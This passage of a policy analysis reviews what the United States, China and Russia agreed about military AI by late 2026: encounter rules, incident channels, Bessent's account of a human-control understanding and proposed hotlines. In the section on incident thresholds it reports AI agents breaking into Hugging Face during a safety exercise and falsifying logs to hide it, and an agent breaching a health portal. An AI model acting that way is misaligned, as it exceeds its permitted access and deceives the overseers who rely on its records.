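For these reasons unilateral limits can't replace a pause, but they are a good first step towards one. Jeong and Yeo suggest that each country train its commanders to question the output of AI systems, without waiting for the other, then use the lessons as material for talks. A navy could likewise build its fallback mode without waiting for its rival, practise with it until crews trusted it, and use it on ordinary patrols because it prevents accidents. If that work raised the navy's payoff for pausing alone from −10 to −5, it could later agree to a pause with a rival it thought only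 50% likely to comply.

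## What have the United States, China and Russia agreed about military AI?

By the end of November 2026 the three governments had agreed on a few principles and several ways of talking to each other, but they had not publicly limited any automated force. Nearly all the commitments are between the United States and China. Russia has agreed with the other two only on a declaration on nuclear risks that does not mention AI, and on some general principles from UN talks.

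A commitment can state a principle, set up a communication channel, regulate encounters between forces, or limit the forces themselves. The table groups the main commitments into these four types and shows what each would contribute to disclosure, checking and a pause.

| Commitment | What it does | What each side discloses | How the other side can check | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | Opens a channel between navies | Concerns about safety, in private | By comparing records of an encounter | None |
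| US-China encounter rules, 2014 | Regulates encounters | What a ship is about to do | By watching and filming | None |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | States a principle on nuclear use | Nothing further | No means | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Opens a channel between governments | Serious AI incidents, once the two agree which ones | Only if it can detect the incident itself | None |
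| Understanding on military AI reported by Scott Bessent, November 2026 | States a principle on major operations | Nothing further | No means | None |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | States a principle and promises talks | Nothing further | By seeing whether the talks happen | None |

No commitment in the table limits forces.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed an agreement to hold regular talks on military safety at sea. It provides for annual meetings, working groups and special meetings, where officers can discuss topics such as how ships should communicate. Unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, it has no rules for what ships may do when they meet.

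The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in November 2014, in a memorandum that is not legally binding. Warships should keep a safe distance, tell each other by radio what they are about to do, and avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at each other. Rules for aircraft followed in 2015. A crew can see and film most violations, as American and Soviet crews did.

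The 2014 rules are harder to apply to uncrewed craft, which may lack the usual radios and may not legally count as vessels. A crewed ship could also obey every rule, including keeping its distance, answering the radio and pointing its gun away from the other ship, while its defences were set to fire automatically.

The US and Chinese militaries met twice in 2026 under the 1998 agreement. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, a working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, and officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for another working group and the annual meeting. They reviewed how both sides had followed the encounter rules and agreed on topics for 2027. The newspaper does not name the topics or mention uncrewed craft. Still, a full year of meetings is an improvement on 2022, when China cancelled meetings on safety at sea in protest over Taiwan.

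A separate group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the two sides discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. In September, the militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Global Times does not report that anyone signed it in November.

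A pause by request needs an officer who will answer the call and has the authority to act on it. The memorandum could settle both points, but the Chinese statement that announced it gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### The 2024 talks and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about how China and others might misuse AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for another round.

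Six months later, on 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026) quotes this statement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* as the forerunner of what the two countries said about AI in 2026.

The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, as the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly could in part, but it would allow AI in the satellites, radars and software used to warn a president of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning, issued with high confidence, would still have the control that the wording requires. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement even as both countries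 showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Neither government offered a way to check the promise, and one would be hard to devise because both would be very reluctant to show foreigners the software in their nuclear command posts. The promise is believable mainly because each leader has his own reasons to want to make the decision himself. It also does not cover clashes between conventional drones.

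### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to Lonergan, Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

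Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The previous exchange was probably the meetings in New York, where the two countries' teams discussed AI, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September.

The announcements use different names for the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, which President Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence. The Chinese account also affirmed that AI must stay under human control.

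Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" the channel. It was apparently still unfinished seven weeks after the announcement. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before their release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Testing methods are among the less sensitive things rivals can share, but a foreign navy would learn little about a drone from a company's checks on a chatbot.

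It is unclear whether the November session took place. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two presidents discussed AI there on 19 November, but there seems to be no public report of a separate meeting by the end of the month. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the session. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House was referring to that summit. Officials could also have met without announcing it.

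The division of labour between officials may be a bigger obstacle than a late meeting, because a pause for automated weapons requires discussing AI and military encounters together. Bessent and He handle AI as well as the economic relationship. The officers who meet in Shanghai and Washington know the ships and the encounter rules, but the published accounts of their November talks don't mention AI.

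### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He worded the agreement in three ways: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

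Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, and the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship. It does not mention military decisions, autonomous weapons or major operations.

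Other reports of the Chinese account go slightly further, though not as far as Bessent did. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* adds that, according to Beijing, Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI.

The White House had not published an account of the meeting when those articles appeared, so Bessent's interview is the main American source for the military wording. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

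| Account | What it reports about AI | Military use? |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi said AI should always remain under human control | Not mentioned |
| Trump, 19 November | He and Xi agreed guardrails were good | Not mentioned |
| Bessent, 20 November | No major military operation without a human involved | Yes |

Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, so Xi had little reason to object if Trump raised the subject. But agreeing with a remark in conversation is not the same as making a commitment. If a Chinese automated battery sank an American drone next year, the United States' only evidence of a Chinese promise would be its own Treasury secretary's account.

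Bessent's three versions also differ in meaning. If people had to take part in "any" military decision, ships could not use their defences in automatic mode unless a sailor who watches and can intervene counts as taking part. The United States is unlikely to have promised that a few weeks after announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command. The version limited to major operations is more plausible, and it would change much less.

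The narrower version would not have stopped the exchange of fire in the strait between East and West. None of the automated replies is obviously a major military action, and nobody decides to launch an operation. A government could also say a human was involved because an admiral had sent the drones there that morning. The term "SI" leaves another gap, because a gun that has followed fixed rules since 1980 may not count as super intelligence or even as AI.

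More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even a short explanation would be useful if it specified which actions are major, whether a person has to approve each one or only be able to stop it, and whether the promise covers automatic replies.

### The three-power declaration

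On the same afternoon, Trump and Xi met President Putin, and the three issued a four-point declaration. Xinhua published it that day as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

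In 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the statement about nuclear war. The leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

The promise of a dialogue is newer but vague, with no date, agenda or named officials. The declaration also sets no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin acknowledged at a news conference that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters. But China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

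Since his first term, Trump has wanted a nuclear arms treaty that includes China, and New START expired in February with nothing to replace it. China refuses, partly because its arsenal is much smaller. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Equal limits would either require those two countries to cut their arsenals by almost 90% or allow China to build thousands more warheads.

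Talks about risks do not raise that difficulty, because countries with very different arsenals can all want to avoid a false alarm. The three could start by extending the Biden-Xi statement to Russia. They could then discuss the software that warns of an attack, which the statement does not cover. The declaration does not commit them to either step.

At the three-way meeting, Xi called for regular high-level exchanges and for mechanisms to prevent crises and communicate during them, according to Global Times. These would have been useful for automated forces too, but the declaration includes none of them. Since Xi hosted the meeting, their absence suggests that the leaders settled for what they could agree on quickly. The United States and Russia therefore still depend on their 1972 and 1989 agreements for encounters between their forces.

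### Which AI incidents would the two governments report?

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September announcements did not specify which incidents the American-Chinese channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Several analysts have since suggested answers in comments to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

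Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. This had just happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

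Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wanted both countries' leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

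None of them offered a formal definition, but applying their remarks to four events shows how much the choice matters.

| Event | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a website during a test | Report | Probably no report | Report as a research accident |
| An AI cyberattack accidentally shuts a hospital | Report | Report | Report if it began in research |
| An AI program disrupts a nuclear command network | Report | Probably report | Report, and tell the leaders |
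| An armed drone fires by mistake in a strait | Not covered | Report if the damage is serious | Unclear |

With a low threshold like Triolo's, the two governments would exchange notices often enough to learn each other's procedures before a dangerous incident. But agents might stray into websites so often that the officials on duty would stop reading the notices carefully. Chan's higher threshold would keep the channel for serious cases, but it would exclude near misses like the false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983.

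The last row shows that these analysts describe a channel mainly for software from AI companies. Triolo thought both governments would first need laws requiring those companies to report serious incidents domestically, then technical staff to handle the notices, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutions. Those staff could explain why an agent had escaped from a test. But if a drone fired in the strait, they would have to call the navy before they could explain why, and by then both sides might have used up their weapons.

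Triolo also said the channel could stay useful during tense periods if both sides trusted it to protect sensitive information. An incident notice, like an accident report, can expose a weakness. Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, so the United States would probably lean toward disclosing too little in its notices.

### Limits on AI cyberattacks and a military hotline

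In September, shortly before Xi's visit, Sisson published more ambitious proposals with Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked.

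Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by someone else, and the victim would struggle to tell whether the rival government had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines under which AI would never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare networks would also get some protection. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's interview two months later illustrates why they would need one.

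These limits would go further than anything the governments have adopted, because each side would give up a particular use of AI. They would be about as hard to check as a gun's software mode. A victim might find a hostile program in its network, but the code would seldom show whether a person had released it. The rule would still be worth having if both sides meant to keep it, since each could order its cyber units to get a person's approval before attacking, and a unit that attacked without approval would be disobeying orders.

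A rule about who starts an attack also doesn't cover the danger that Jiang himself describes, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. The first country would say it hadn't started anything. Two sides can escalate even if each only ever "responds", as happens with the automated defences in the strait.

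Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other treated it as deliberate. "Under investigation" is the most valuable message, because a government can send it honestly within minutes, long before its engineers know what went wrong.

The hotline would supply only the signal for a pause. If West reported that a shot was under investigation, East's systems would keep firing unless somebody switched them to manual mode. The two sides could fix this by agreeing on an action to go with the message. For example, the side that sent it would immediately put its own systems in the area into manual mode, and the other side would do the same when it received the message.

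The greater doubt is whether anyone would answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, points to China's refusal to take American calls about the balloon in 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If she is right, the leaders would have to authorize duty officers in advance to receive a message and carry out a fixed response. That is a strong reason to agree on the response in peacetime.

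Neither the United States nor China has publicly endorsed the proposals. China may find it easier to organise a reply, because its foreign ministry's arms-control department handles AI along with missiles and nuclear weapons. In Washington, responsibility for AI is divided among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon, other agencies and now the Treasury.

### Confidence-building or arms control?

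Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks on 6 November, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures. She says they are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's innovation or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

The September agreement looks like a failure if judged as arms control, since it limits nothing and nobody can verify it. It can still succeed as a confidence-building measure if the governments send accurate notices, answer each other and do so often enough to build a record.

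The United States and China could agree on a channel partly because it lets them work on AI's risks without giving up its military advantages. Both see those advantages in areas from intelligence and targeting to autonomous movement, and both fear the risks, particularly in decisions about nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. He thought China would be reluctant to accept restraint because it was close to catching up.

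Lonergan's description fits the channel better than it fits the promise Bessent announced two weeks after her article appeared. A promise never to launch a major operation without a person involved would rule out one way of using weapons, so it would count as arms control even under CNAS's narrow definition. But only one government has reported the promise and neither has defined it, so it doesn't restrain anyone yet. For now it does less to build confidence than the maritime meetings, where officers discuss particular encounters.

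A pause protocol would require more of both countries than any of the measures Lonergan describes. They could still build one from such measures, starting with a notice, then adding an agreed reply, and only later a change of mode.

### Agreements among many states

China, Russia and the United States have also taken part, to different degrees, in wider efforts to set rules. One is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. The organisers did not invite Russia. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not.

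Neither the United States nor China signed the document produced at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did. The document called for human responsibility over AI weapons, clear chains of command, careful testing, and some sharing of information about national oversight where security allowed. These measures are modest, and the United States had accepted similar ones in its own 2023 declaration. The summits have therefore lost the support of the two countries whose automated forces are most likely to encounter each other.

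In late 2025, a large majority of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it, but China did not. The United States had promised in 2022 that people would make every critical decision about nuclear use, so its vote does not mean that it wants machines to launch missiles. The vote suggests that nuclear powers would rather state their own limits than have other states set them.

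The United States, China and Russia have accepted common language about autonomous weapons only in talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, and in November the members agreed to keep working towards a possible accord by 2028.

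The principles do not require states to disclose settings, accept inspections or have a procedure for standing weapons down. The September description does not distinguish a gun's automatic mode from its manual one, so a 2028 accord would need separate wording about modes before two navies could use it to decide what to switch off.
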